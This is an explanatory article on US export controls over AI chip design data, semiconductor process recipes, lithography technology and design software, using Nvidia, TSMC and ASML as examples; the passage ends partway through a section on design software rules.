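# Export controls on AI chip design tools and semiconductor intellectual property held by Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

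## What chip firms hold and what the law calls an export

Export controls on chip design tools and semiconductor intellectual property require a company to get a government licence before it passes certain designs, software or technical knowledge to a foreign person or country. The United States has the most extensive controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Netherlands, home of the machine maker ASML, and Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC, have their own laws.

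Public debate about these controls has mostly been about finished chips, especially the processors Nvidia sells for training and running AI models. But making these chips takes a great deal of knowledge, and a country that acquired it could in time make them itself. Since 2018 the US government has tried to keep China from doing this. According to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the government's stated aims are to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and the means of making them, and to slow the growth of competing Chinese capabilities.

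Critics reply that the firms already guard their secrets to protect their profits, so legal compulsion adds little. Judging this argument requires knowing what the secrets are, who holds them, and which ways of sharing them legally count as exports.

### From idea to wafer

An AI chip begins as an architecture. Nvidia's engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats those units will handle, and how data will move between the units, the memory and neighbouring chips. They record these decisions in specifications and test them in simulators, programs that predict how fast a design would run. Nvidia publishes an outline of each architecture because programmers need one. It keeps the details secret, along with the record of alternatives its engineers tried and dropped, part of which exists only in their memories.

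Engineers then turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which defines what each block of circuitry does in each cycle of the chip's clock. The result is a large set of text files, plus test programs that look for errors before manufacturing begins. Designers license some ready-made blocks, called IP cores, from companies such as Arm. This code is probably more useful to a competitor than any other file in the sequence, because engineers can read it, alter it and adapt it to a different factory.

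The designer needs electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn code into something a factory can make. One program translates the code into a network of logic gates. Others place the gates on the chip's surface, route the wires between them and check that signals will arrive on time. These programs are of little use without information about the factory, such as how close together two wires can run and how the transistors behave electrically. TSMC supplies this information in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that customers receive under confidentiality agreements. The designer therefore has some of TSMC's knowledge well before it sends TSMC a design. The software produces a layout file, which describes every shape on every layer of the chip. This file contains Nvidia's design and traces of TSMC's process. It fits only that process, so another factory would have to redo the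 physical design.

TSMC uses the layout file to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of them. Light blurs very fine patterns, so engineers first distort the shapes in software to make the blurred image come out right. Someone could in principle steal a mask, but the model used to calculate these corrections is more valuable. TSMC's engineers tune it on measurements from their own wafers.

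TSMC builds many copies of the chip on a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. Over many hundreds of steps, machines lay down thin films, etch parts of them away, implant atoms and polish the surface. A process recipe sets the temperature, pressure, gas mixture and duration of each step. The recipes are files stored on the factory's computers and in the machines. TSMC also keeps years of data on how small changes in a recipe affect yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Much of what its engineers know is hard to write down. Someone who has spent ten years on a process may recognise a fault from the pattern of defects it leaves, and another company can gain that skill only if the engineer moves there or teaches someone who works there.

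Lithography, which prints each mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, recurs throughout the recipe. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. ASML holds the drawings, control software and calibration data, and its field engineers know from experience how to keep the machines running in customers' factories. Suppliers hold some of the rest, notably Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics. A customer who buys a machine can use it but doesn't get the drawings or supplier network needed to build another.

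Nvidia holds chip designs but has no advanced factory. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls such a company "fabless", meaning that it has its chips made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is a foundry, and its knowledge is of manufacturing processes, while ASML's is of chipmaking machines.

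Nvidia, TSMC and ASML own little of the design software. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German group Siemens sell most of it. ASML offers programs that calculate mask corrections, and Nvidia writes tools for its own use, but a rule on "design tools" mainly affects the three software vendors. Khan counted design software and licences to chip designs among the "chokepoints" in China's supply chains, meaning inputs that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies could then provide. China had put 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies into factories and 17 percent into chip design firms. Equipment and materials together got 8 percent, and design software got less than that. In January 2021, before most of the present controls existed, Khan therefore expected China to keep needing foreign design software even if its other efforts succeeded.

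### Goods, software and technology

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, the three kinds of item named in BIS's *Part 738*, the chapter on the control list. A commodity is a physical good, such as a lithography machine, and an EDA program is software. "Technology" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), reproduces the regulatory text, which defines it as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, computer-aided design files and conversation. Nvidia's layout files, TSMC's recipes and ASML's drawings are therefore all technology, and so is an engineer's spoken account of any of them.

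Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, everything inside the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made items are too, if they contain enough controlled American content. For most destinations, including China, that means more than 25 percent of the item's value. The threshold also applies to technology, so a foreign company that combines controlled US technology with its own must calculate the American share and file a one-time report before it can rely on the exemption. For certain chipmaking equipment, any amount of controlled American content is enough. Most items that are subject to the EAR can still go to most places without a licence.

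To find out whether an item needs an export licence, an exporter starts by looking up its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, each with five groups. The 2008 edition of *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains that the first digit of an ECCN gives the category and the letter after it gives the group. In 3E001, which covers certain chip technology, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology; a D would mean software. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless the buyer, the use or the destination is a problem.

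Each entry on the list also has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The exporter checks these against the Commerce Country Chart in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which sets licence requirements by destination and reason for control. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, describes an existing licence requirement for advanced AI chips that depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country.

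A company subject to a licence requirement can still export if BIS approves its application. BIS attaches a review policy to each requirement, which tells applicants how officials will approach a request. Officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial and grant them under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application. BIS chose this last policy in the November 2026 rule for exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A control's practical effect can therefore change a great deal while the list stays the same. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 2025 the government first required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell its H20 chip in China and then, in August, approved the sales on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

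Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them listed items and many unlisted ones. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, is the best-known company on it. Because the list works by name, a company can try to avoid the controls by reorganising. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly moved research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing technology from American firms. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this kind of gap with a rule that would cover any company at least half owned by listed ones, though it is not clear that the rule would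 have covered Honor, which Huawei had sold outright. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### What counts as an export

A machine has to be shipped, but knowledge can be exported in other ways. BIS defines an export to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so an engineer in California who emails a layout file to a colleague in Shanghai has exported it. The University of Pittsburgh's guidance for its researchers also lists telephone discussions, faxes and internet posts as examples. If someone in Taiwan forwards a US-origin file to China, the regulations call it a reexport, and the same licence questions arise.

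An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. If a company in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national there, the release counts as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Release covers spoken and written exchanges, as well as visual inspection that reveals the technology, so a tour past a machine with its covers off might qualify. *Deemed Exports*, a BIS guidance page, lists US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", who include refugees, as exempt. Many chip engineers in the United States hold temporary work visas and are not exempt, though whether a release to them needs a licence depends on the ECCN and the country.

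Deemed exports cover source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Showing a Chinese engineer in a California office the source code of a vendor's EDA program is therefore a deemed export, but letting the engineer run the compiled program is not.

The parallel concept abroad is the deemed reexport, which matters for employers with international staff. If TSMC or ASML shows controlled US technology to an employee from a third country, it may need US permission. BIS exempts several cases, including permanent, regular employees whose employer has screened them for substantive contacts with D:5 countries, had them sign a non-disclosure agreement and kept the records. An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk, but nationality alone does not bar access.

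Companies also store files on servers in many countries, and BIS has rules for when this counts as an export. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the file stays encrypted to a recognised standard from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. Passing through such a country on the internet does not count as storage. The protection ends when somebody decrypts the file, because reading it is a release. Handing over a password can also require authorisation if the person doing so knows it will lead to an unauthorised release.

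A software key that lets a customer run a program, or renews the right to run it, has the same export classification as the program. Suppose an EDA vendor lawfully sells its tools to a Chinese design firm and BIS later adds that firm to the Entity List. The firm already has the tools installed, but from that day the vendor needs a licence to send the next renewal key.

### Published information

Much knowledge about chips falls outside these rules. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. This covers material released through open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, public websites and conferences that the interested public can attend. It also covers a manuscript that an author submits to a journal for publication, even if the reviewers are foreign.

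Related exclusions cover published patents, material taught in university catalogue courses, and research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A professor at an American university may therefore teach transistor physics to Chinese students without a licence. The research exclusion applies only while the university or company intends to publish, and once it decides to keep a result proprietary, BIS treats that result as subject to the EAR.

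What the law covers therefore depends partly on the firms' own choices. It covers trade secrets because their owners keep them secret, but not an unclassified design that its owner posts on an open website, or the architecture papers Nvidia has already published. BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion for published material. Some encryption software, and files ready to feed into a machine that makes firearms, can stay controlled after somebody posts them online. As of August 2026, there was no such exception for chip designs.

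### Goods made abroad with American tools

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to items that a company makes outside the United States, if it makes them with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology or software. For example, if a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for a Huawei phone, the chip may have no American parts and never enter the United States, but the factory etches it on a machine built from American technology. Since BIS expanded the rule in 2020, that chip has been subject to the EAR, and the factory needs a licence to deliver it. BIS has since written other versions for other products, buyers and countries. The version for advanced AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its rule of November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues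 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Theft and voluntary transfer

A firm's secrets can be stolen or transferred voluntarily. In a theft, someone takes the knowledge without permission, such as when an employee copies recipe files before joining a rival or an intruder gets into a server. In a voluntary transfer, the firm passes the knowledge on through a sale, licence, joint venture or support contract. The recipient may end up with the same file either way, but the law has to change the taker's conduct to prevent a theft and the firm's conduct to prevent a voluntary transfer.

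A chip firm and its government both want to prevent theft. The firm loses money if a file is stolen, so it has reason to pay for locks, access logs and lawyers whether or not a regulation requires them. Export law adds another offence for the thief. BIS requires authorisation for any act that releases controlled technology "to yourself or another person", which would cover an intruder who reads a restricted file with a stolen password. However, this requirement does not make theft harder, because thieves act without authorisation anyway.

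A firm that transfers technology voluntarily is paid for it. The firm will weigh the price against the risk of helping a future competitor, and may well refuse for that reason alone, but it has no commercial reason to consider the military uses that worry a government. Such transfers are ordinary business. Khan names licensing, investment, and mergers and acquisitions as the routes by which Chinese companies gain access to semiconductor technology. The Congressional Research Service reports that American joint ventures and research in China have supported some Chinese advances in chips. As of September 2025, it listed research and development, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the channels still open to China.

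A transfer can violate export controls even when the technology's owner agrees to it. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty over its sales of EDA tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. BIS had put the university, a military institution, on the Entity List in 2015, which restricted exports to it.

Some cases are harder to classify. An engineer who changes employers takes along experience that no court could order returned, and the line between general skill and a former employer's secret is often unclear. Pressure can also make it unclear whether a firm has consented to a transfer. China requires foreign firms in strategic sectors to work with a partner tied to the government, and the Congressional Research Service warned that officials there might press for technology through the research centre that Nvidia announced for Shanghai in May 2025. A firm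 under such pressure can still refuse and lose some or all of its Chinese business, so a transfer it agrees to counts as voluntary. A licence requirement could help the firm by giving it a reason to refuse that does not depend on its own willingness to lose the market.

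## Which technical data need an export licence

BIS classifies technical data by the item it helps someone to make, so the Commerce Control List has no entry for trade secrets or for chip designs as such. To classify a file, an exporter looks up the chip or machine it describes, then finds the technology entry that refers back to that item. A layout file for an AI processor can therefore have a very different legal status from a file in the same format for a washing machine chip.

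Most entries cover technology for the "development" or "production" of an item. Development includes every stage before serial production, such as design research, layouts and prototypes. Production includes manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing. Many chip entries leave out a third term, "use", which refers to installing, operating, maintaining and repairing the item.

A General Technology Note also limits the entries to technology "required" for the item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. The layout of an AI chip's arithmetic units clearly meets this test, but the layout of a standard port that the same company also puts on its cheapest chips probably doesn't. Companies usually make this judgement themselves, although they can ask BIS for a ruling.

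### From the chip to its design files

The main entry for technical data on chips is 3E001. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, it covers technology for developing or producing most of the chips, chipmaking equipment and materials in the electronics category. BIS controls much of this technology for national security reasons, which for these items means that exports to nearly every country need a licence. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, which BIS controls for regional stability reasons and which requires a licence for fewer countries.

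BIS set the present limits of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They rest on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models run largely on such operations. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A data sheet normally gives the doubled figure, so an exporter can multiply that by the bit length. This puts different number formats on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit ones both give 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

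The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, but all advanced processes use these. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips, with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

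A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a. With 500 square millimetres, its density is 4 and it falls under 3A090.b. With 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and neither paragraph applies. The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones that a customer could wire together. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are covered only if their TPP is at least 4,800, which excludes many gaming chips.

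Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the rate halves and the bit length doubles. The rule counts only dense operations, not the doubled rate Nvidia advertises for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros. The die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.

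The H100 is therefore a 3A090.a chip, and 3E001 covers the technology required to develop or produce it. That includes the hardware-description code, the layout file, and any specification detailed enough to show how the chip reaches its speed. Nvidia's record of designs its engineers tried and dropped is harder to classify. It is development information, and a competitor would learn from it, but it is debatable whether a rejected design is "required" for the chip that replaced it.

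ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing or producing the computers and assemblies in 4A090, which contain a chip that meets the 3A090 limits. Nvidia's drawings for an H100 server board are an example. The entry does not cover "use" technology for these machines, so it normally excludes a customer's operating manual. It also covers technology for some other high-performance computers, for which BIS adds national security as a reason for control.

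### Which countries need a licence

BIS has changed which destinations require a licence for AI chip technology several times. In January 2025, its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export 3A090.a items to any country. That May, BIS said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

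The text stayed in the regulations, and by the summer of 2026 two parts of them conflicted. eCFR's *Regional stability* still required a licence worldwide for technology for 3A090.a chips. The licence table in 3E001 listed only countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. D:1 and D:4 cover national security and missile concerns. A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners, including the Netherlands and Taiwan.

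On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country still needed a licence wherever they operated, because that requirement dated from 2023. The promise not to enforce covered only deals without such companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In November 2026 BIS restored the requirement for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that the change also applies to related technology. In the five added countries, however, BIS exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Throughout these changes, a company sending an AI chip design to China has needed a licence.

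It has also had little chance of getting one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In the June 2026 text, this applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both limits, with a bandwidth of about 3,350. But the easier policy covers only "commodities", which excludes technology, so an application to send the H100's layout file would still meet a presumption of denial. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because a chip supplies a fixed amount of computing power, while a design can be used to make many chips and to develop better designs.

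If an Nvidia engineer in California wants to send the H100 layout file to a colleague at the company's Shanghai office, Nvidia needs a licence and should expect a refusal. The file is of US origin and describes a 3A090.a chip, so it is 3E001 technology, and China is in Country Group D:5. Sending the file to an Nvidia employee doesn't remove the licence requirement, and the usual licence exception for technology isn't available because BIS has closed it for 3A090.

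If the file described a small gaming chip outside 3A090, it would probably fall under 3E991, which covers technology for many ordinary chips. BIS controls 3E991 only for anti-terrorism reasons, which don't by themselves require a licence for China. Nvidia could send the file without a licence unless the recipient or intended use was separately restricted, or the chip contained a processor core that brought the file under 3E002. An American company can therefore run a design team in Shanghai if it divides the work carefully.

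BIS also restricts the export of some chip designs from China. If a company headquartered in China uses software subject to the EAR to develop production technology for an AI chip, it may need a US licence to send that technology abroad. The section on regional stability exempts transfers to A:5 and A:6 countries. Since Taiwan is in A:6, a Chinese designer could send the chip's layout to TSMC without breaching this rule. Any restriction would then have to come from the rules that apply to the foundry.

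### Process recipes and machine data

A manufacturing recipe is harder to classify than a chip design, because a foundry uses the same process for many customers' chips. TSMC makes the H100 with recipes closely related to those it has used for phone processors. A recipe for one etching step helps to produce an H100, but is hard to call peculiarly responsible for the chip's performance. 3E001 may therefore miss much of the knowledge needed to manufacture the H100, though it covers the design fairly well.

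BIS has avoided this problem for the newest processes by defining the controlled technology by the type of transistor it produces. ECCN 3E905 covers process technology for gate-all-around field-effect transistors (GAAFETs), in which the gate surrounds the channel. TSMC uses them in its 2-nanometre process. The entry expressly includes process recipes and applies regardless of the finished chip's function or TPP.

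Entry 3E905 covers process technology at a wafer production facility. It excludes layout files, EDA tools and any other technology used to produce the layout, as well as vertical gate-all-around structures like those in flash memory and information for qualifying or maintaining a machine. Process design kits are outside both 3E905 and 3E001 unless they contain libraries for chips listed in 3A001, an older entry for sensitive electronics. TSMC can therefore give most customers a design kit for its 2-nanometre process without triggering either entry. Nvidia's layouts may still be controlled, because a layout outside 3E905 can still be 3E001 technology.

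A company needs authorisation to send 3E905 technology to any country, for reasons of both national security and regional stability. BIS normally cites regional stability only when a control has no multilateral agreement behind it. It cited both reasons here because several partners had adopted similar rules but the relevant international regime had not, as it explained in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the September rule that created the entry. A licence exception allows exports to countries that BIS recognises as having equivalent controls, which gives other governments a reason to adopt them. Where the exception does not apply, BIS presumes approval for partner countries and denial for those in Country Groups D:1 and D:5, and reviews other applications case by case.

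The 3E99x entries cover most technology for chipmaking machines. BIS has moved technology for the most advanced lithography, etching and deposition equipment from 3E001 to 3E992. Under 3E992, technology for machines like ASML's needs a licence only for Macau and the D:5 countries. 3E993 covers technology for somewhat less precise machines, and 3E994 covers technology for another group of equipment. Both require a licence only when the recipient's Entity List entry carries footnote 5, a designation BIS uses mainly for companies in China's chip industry. 3E991 covers technology for ordinary chips and for older manufacturing and test equipment, and unlike the other three it extends to "use".

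Suppose ASML's staff in the Netherlands write a service manual for a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine in China, and take some of the text from engineers in San Diego, where ASML makes light sources. The manual is a Dutch product, so the 25 percent threshold applies, and ASML has to classify the American passages first.

The manual's instructions for replacing a worn part or checking the alignment of the laser are "use" technology. 3E992 covers only development and production technology, so these instructions would not count towards the 25 percent threshold if the manual went to an ordinary Chinese factory. Passages that explain how to build the light source would count. Instructions for modifying an immersion machine to print finer features and align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres would also count, because 3E992 has a separate paragraph for such upgrades. If the passages that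 count make up 10 percent of the manual's value, the manual is outside the EAR once ASML has filed its one-time report. If they make up 40 percent, ASML needs a US licence.

The answer changes if ASML simply forwards the San Diego document, because that document is of US origin and no percentage applies. BIS also requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced chips. A page on cleaning a filter could then need a licence, and the result of the 25 percent calculation might also change. Dutch law applies to the manual separately.

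### Foreign staff and the September 2024 rule

BIS exempts deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals within the United States, from its regional stability controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. If an Nvidia employee from Shanghai flew to California and read the H100 layout there, this would be a deemed export to China but would need no licence under these controls, though one might still be needed if 3E002 applied. Carrying a copy home would be an ordinary export, subject to the licence requirement described above.

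GAAFET process technology (3E905) is the main exception. Under BIS's September 2024 rule, foreign nationals in the United States need a licence to see it only if their most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country. For people from those countries who were already employees or contractors on 6 September 2024, BIS issued a general licence, which companies can use without applying. It also covers later versions of the same technology. The employer had to file a first report within 60 days and must report every year after that. If one of these employees leaves or is dismissed, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days.

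For example, any 2-nanometre recipe at TSMC's Arizona plant is subject to the EAR, even though TSMC developed the process in Taiwan. TSMC may show the recipe without a licence to a Taiwanese engineer or to a Chinese citizen who is a US permanent resident. It may also show it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa whom it employed by the September 2024 date, but it must include the release in its reports. To show it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa hired after that date, TSMC needs an individual licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

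Emailing the same recipe to Taiwan is an ordinary export, and 3E905 requires authorisation for it even though the process came from Taiwan. A second general licence allows such transfers to recipients in A:5 and A:6 countries, but only if the development or production work had begun by 6 September 2024. TSMC would need a licence or another exception for newer work.

BIS gave two reasons for being lenient with existing staff and partnerships. First, American companies have trouble hiring and keeping people with the necessary expertise, and a strict rule could have disrupted supply chains and weakened the US lead. Second, chip technology is mostly proprietary, and companies have "a strong incentive to protect" it by limiting access, vetting employees and requiring non-disclosure agreements. BIS wanted the reports so it could see which foreign nationals were working with the technology.

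This second reason is close to the critics' case against compulsion, and it comes from BIS, the agency that writes the controls. But BIS applied it narrowly, relying on company precautions for existing employees and for continuing work with allied countries. It still required licences for new Chinese recruits and for transfers to China. The precautions it listed also protect against leaks but would not stop a company that has decided to sell.

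The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American industry by revenue, filed its comments on 5 November 2024, the day the first reports fell due. It supported the general licences and said companies needed them to keep staff and continue international projects. Its complaints were mostly about drafting. It asked whether a company must file a departure report when an employee stays but becomes a permanent resident, and whether annual reports for staff and foreign partners should be separate or combined. It also said the information BIS asked for seemed better suited to transfers between companies than to releases to employees.

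The association asked whether the exemptions for existing staff cover everyone who was already employed or only those who already had access to the technology. BIS described them in the introduction to the rule as covering people who already had access, but the regulations mention only people who already had jobs. A Chinese engineer who worked on FinFETs in September 2024 could therefore move to the GAAFET team without a licence only if employment alone is enough. The June 2026 text on regional stability still refers only to employment, which favours that reading. The association also asked what a "wafer production facility" was, and suggested a minimum number of wafers over a set period. Without such a threshold, it is unclear whether the rule covers a research line that makes a few test wafers. As of August 2026, 3E905 still did not define the term.

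The association's largest request was to let 3E905 technology move freely within corporate groups headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country. It argued that this would not raise the risk of diversion to China, and that BIS was spending officials' time on applications it already intended to approve. The change would let a company like TSMC send its own recipe home without applying for a licence. BIS has since partly met this request. In 2024 it presumed approval only for Group A:1, and by June 2026 it had added A:5 and A:6, but a company without an exception still has to apply and wait. The argument about diversion is plausible for transfers that stay in the group, but it assumes that affiliates control access as well as the parent does, and an exemption would leave BIS with less information about whether they do.

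The association also found an inconsistency in the rules on masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography. BIS had imposed a worldwide licence requirement on masks for less sensitive chips, and on the technology for making them, while masks for the more sensitive chips in 3A001 had lighter controls. The association asked for the lighter controls in both cases. In June 2026 BIS was still applying the worldwide requirement.

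### Which internal data are controlled

The table below assumes that the data are unpublished and subject to the EAR, except in the last row. The entries for China apply to a recipient who is not on the Entity List and has no connection with an advanced chip plant. The last column covers a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

| Internal data | Status | Licence to send it to China? | Licence to show it to a Chinese citizen in the United States? |
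|---|---|---|---|
| Code and layout for an H100-class chip | Controlled (3E001) | Yes | Usually no |
| Board and server designs for such chips | Controlled (4E001) | Yes | Usually no |
| Layout of an ordinary chip outside 3A090 | Largely uncontrolled (3E991) | Usually no | Usually no |
| GAAFET process recipes | Controlled (3E905) | Yes | Yes for staff hired after 6 September 2024; a general licence covers earlier staff |
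| FinFET process recipes | Partly controlled (3E001) | Only if "required" for a listed chip | Usually no |
| Process design kits | Partly controlled | Usually no, unless they include libraries for 3A001 chips | Usually no |
| Drawings for advanced lithography machines | Controlled (3E992) | Yes | No |
| Service manuals for those machines | Partly controlled (3E992) | Only for content on development, production or certain upgrades | No |
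| Published architecture papers | Uncontrolled | No | No |

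## Restrictions on chip design software

A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's layout files can still try to design a rival chip, but it needs electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most commercial EDA software falls under ECCN 3D991, a catch-all entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so vendors can normally sell it to Chinese customers without a licence. Until 2022 the main exceptions were customers that BIS restricted by name, such as the telecom equipment makers ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. BIS has since added controls that depend on what the software can do and where the customer will have its chips made.

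### Software for gate-all-around chips

The first of these controls began in December 2021, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict software for designing chips with GAAFETs, the transistors used in the newest processes. In August 2022 BIS published its version, ECCN 3D006 (Federal Register, 2022), which took effect on 14 October. BIS argued that these transistors are essential for processes of 3 nanometres and below, and that they would make chips faster, more efficient and more resistant to radiation, which matters for military satellites.

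To fall under 3D006, software must be "specially designed" for developing chips with a GAAFET structure. It must also be specially designed either to turn a chip's hardware-description code into a layout file in GDSII or an equivalent format, or to optimise a circuit's power use or timing. Exports to China need a licence, while a licence exception can cover some exports to partner countries.

The phrase "specially designed" is hard to apply to EDA software because the same program can often lay out chips with either older FinFET transistors or GAAFETs, depending on which foundry's process design kit (PDK) the engineer loads. BIS acknowledged that the test could be difficult to apply and asked companies which features were particularly suited to GAAFET circuits. It also specified that a vendor needs a licence to export a tool that meets the test, with or without a PDK.

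Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens complained publicly about the ambiguity. Richardson and Aarne report in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that the vendors adjusted their products to comply and kept selling Chinese engineers similar tools without GAAFET functions. Richardson and Aarne call this a loophole, but it is also roughly what the rule asked for, since the customers lost the GAAFET functions. The larger limitation is that the H100 uses FinFETs, so a Chinese company could keep buying the tools to design a chip of that generation unless BIS had put the company on the Entity List.

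### Chips to be made in China

BIS addressed FinFET designs in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One clause requires a licence for design software and related technology if the exporter knows that the customer will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers ordinary circuit design tools, which BIS calls ECAD, and TCAD, which simulates the physics of transistors and of the steps that make them. Logic chips are "advanced-node" if they use non-planar transistors, which include FinFETs and GAAFETs, or a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer. The rule also changed the definition for memory chips, which now depends on the area of a memory cell or on how much data the chip stores per square millimetre.

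This clause applies to any program subject to the EAR, whatever its classification on the control list. Suppose a design company in Beijing uses an American 3D991 tool to lay out a 7-nanometre AI chip. The vendor needs a licence if the Chinese foundry SMIC will make the chip in Shanghai. If TSMC will make it in Taiwan, the clause doesn't apply, but TSMC has to check the customer under separate rules for foundries.

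Under the EAR, the vendor's duty depends on what it knows or has reason to know. EDA vendors are better placed than most exporters to learn how their products will be used, because their tools have to work with a particular foundry's PDK and their engineers often help customers set up the two together. A customer who asks for help with the PDK for SMIC's FinFET process has effectively told the vendor where the chip will be made. The vendor learns less from customers who need no help, and a customer who designs for a foundry outside China can later move the project to a Chinese one, though that means redoing much of the physical design.

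BIS presented the clause as a clarification of an existing restriction, which suggests it thought some earlier sales had also needed a licence.

### Keys and renewals

The same rule gave a software key the classification of the program it unlocks. Vendors had to comply with this provision from 2 December 2024, when the rule took effect, but had until the end of the month to comply with its new list entries. A licence to export a program also covers the program's keys until the licence expires, unless its terms exclude them. It does not cover upgrades. BIS did not change its existing policies on keys that switch on dormant features in a program the customer already uses.

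The rule doesn't require vendors to cancel licence keys that customers already have, so it takes longer to affect customers with longer contracts. Richardson and Aarne found one estimate that Huawei's EDA contracts typically ran for a year and another that licences typically lasted three. A company that BIS lists just after a renewal may therefore be able to keep using the software for years, though without new versions.

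Some vendors also let customers run programs over the internet. The law firm Thompson Hine says the clause on keys may cover some of these services, but the rule doesn't mention software sold this way. BIS asked for comments on whether it should address other ways of controlling access to software.

### Packaging, multipatterning and mask correction

The December 2024 rule also created two list entries that cover design software by function. Both include programs for developing or producing certain chipmaking machines, but their other paragraphs matter more to chip designers and foundries.

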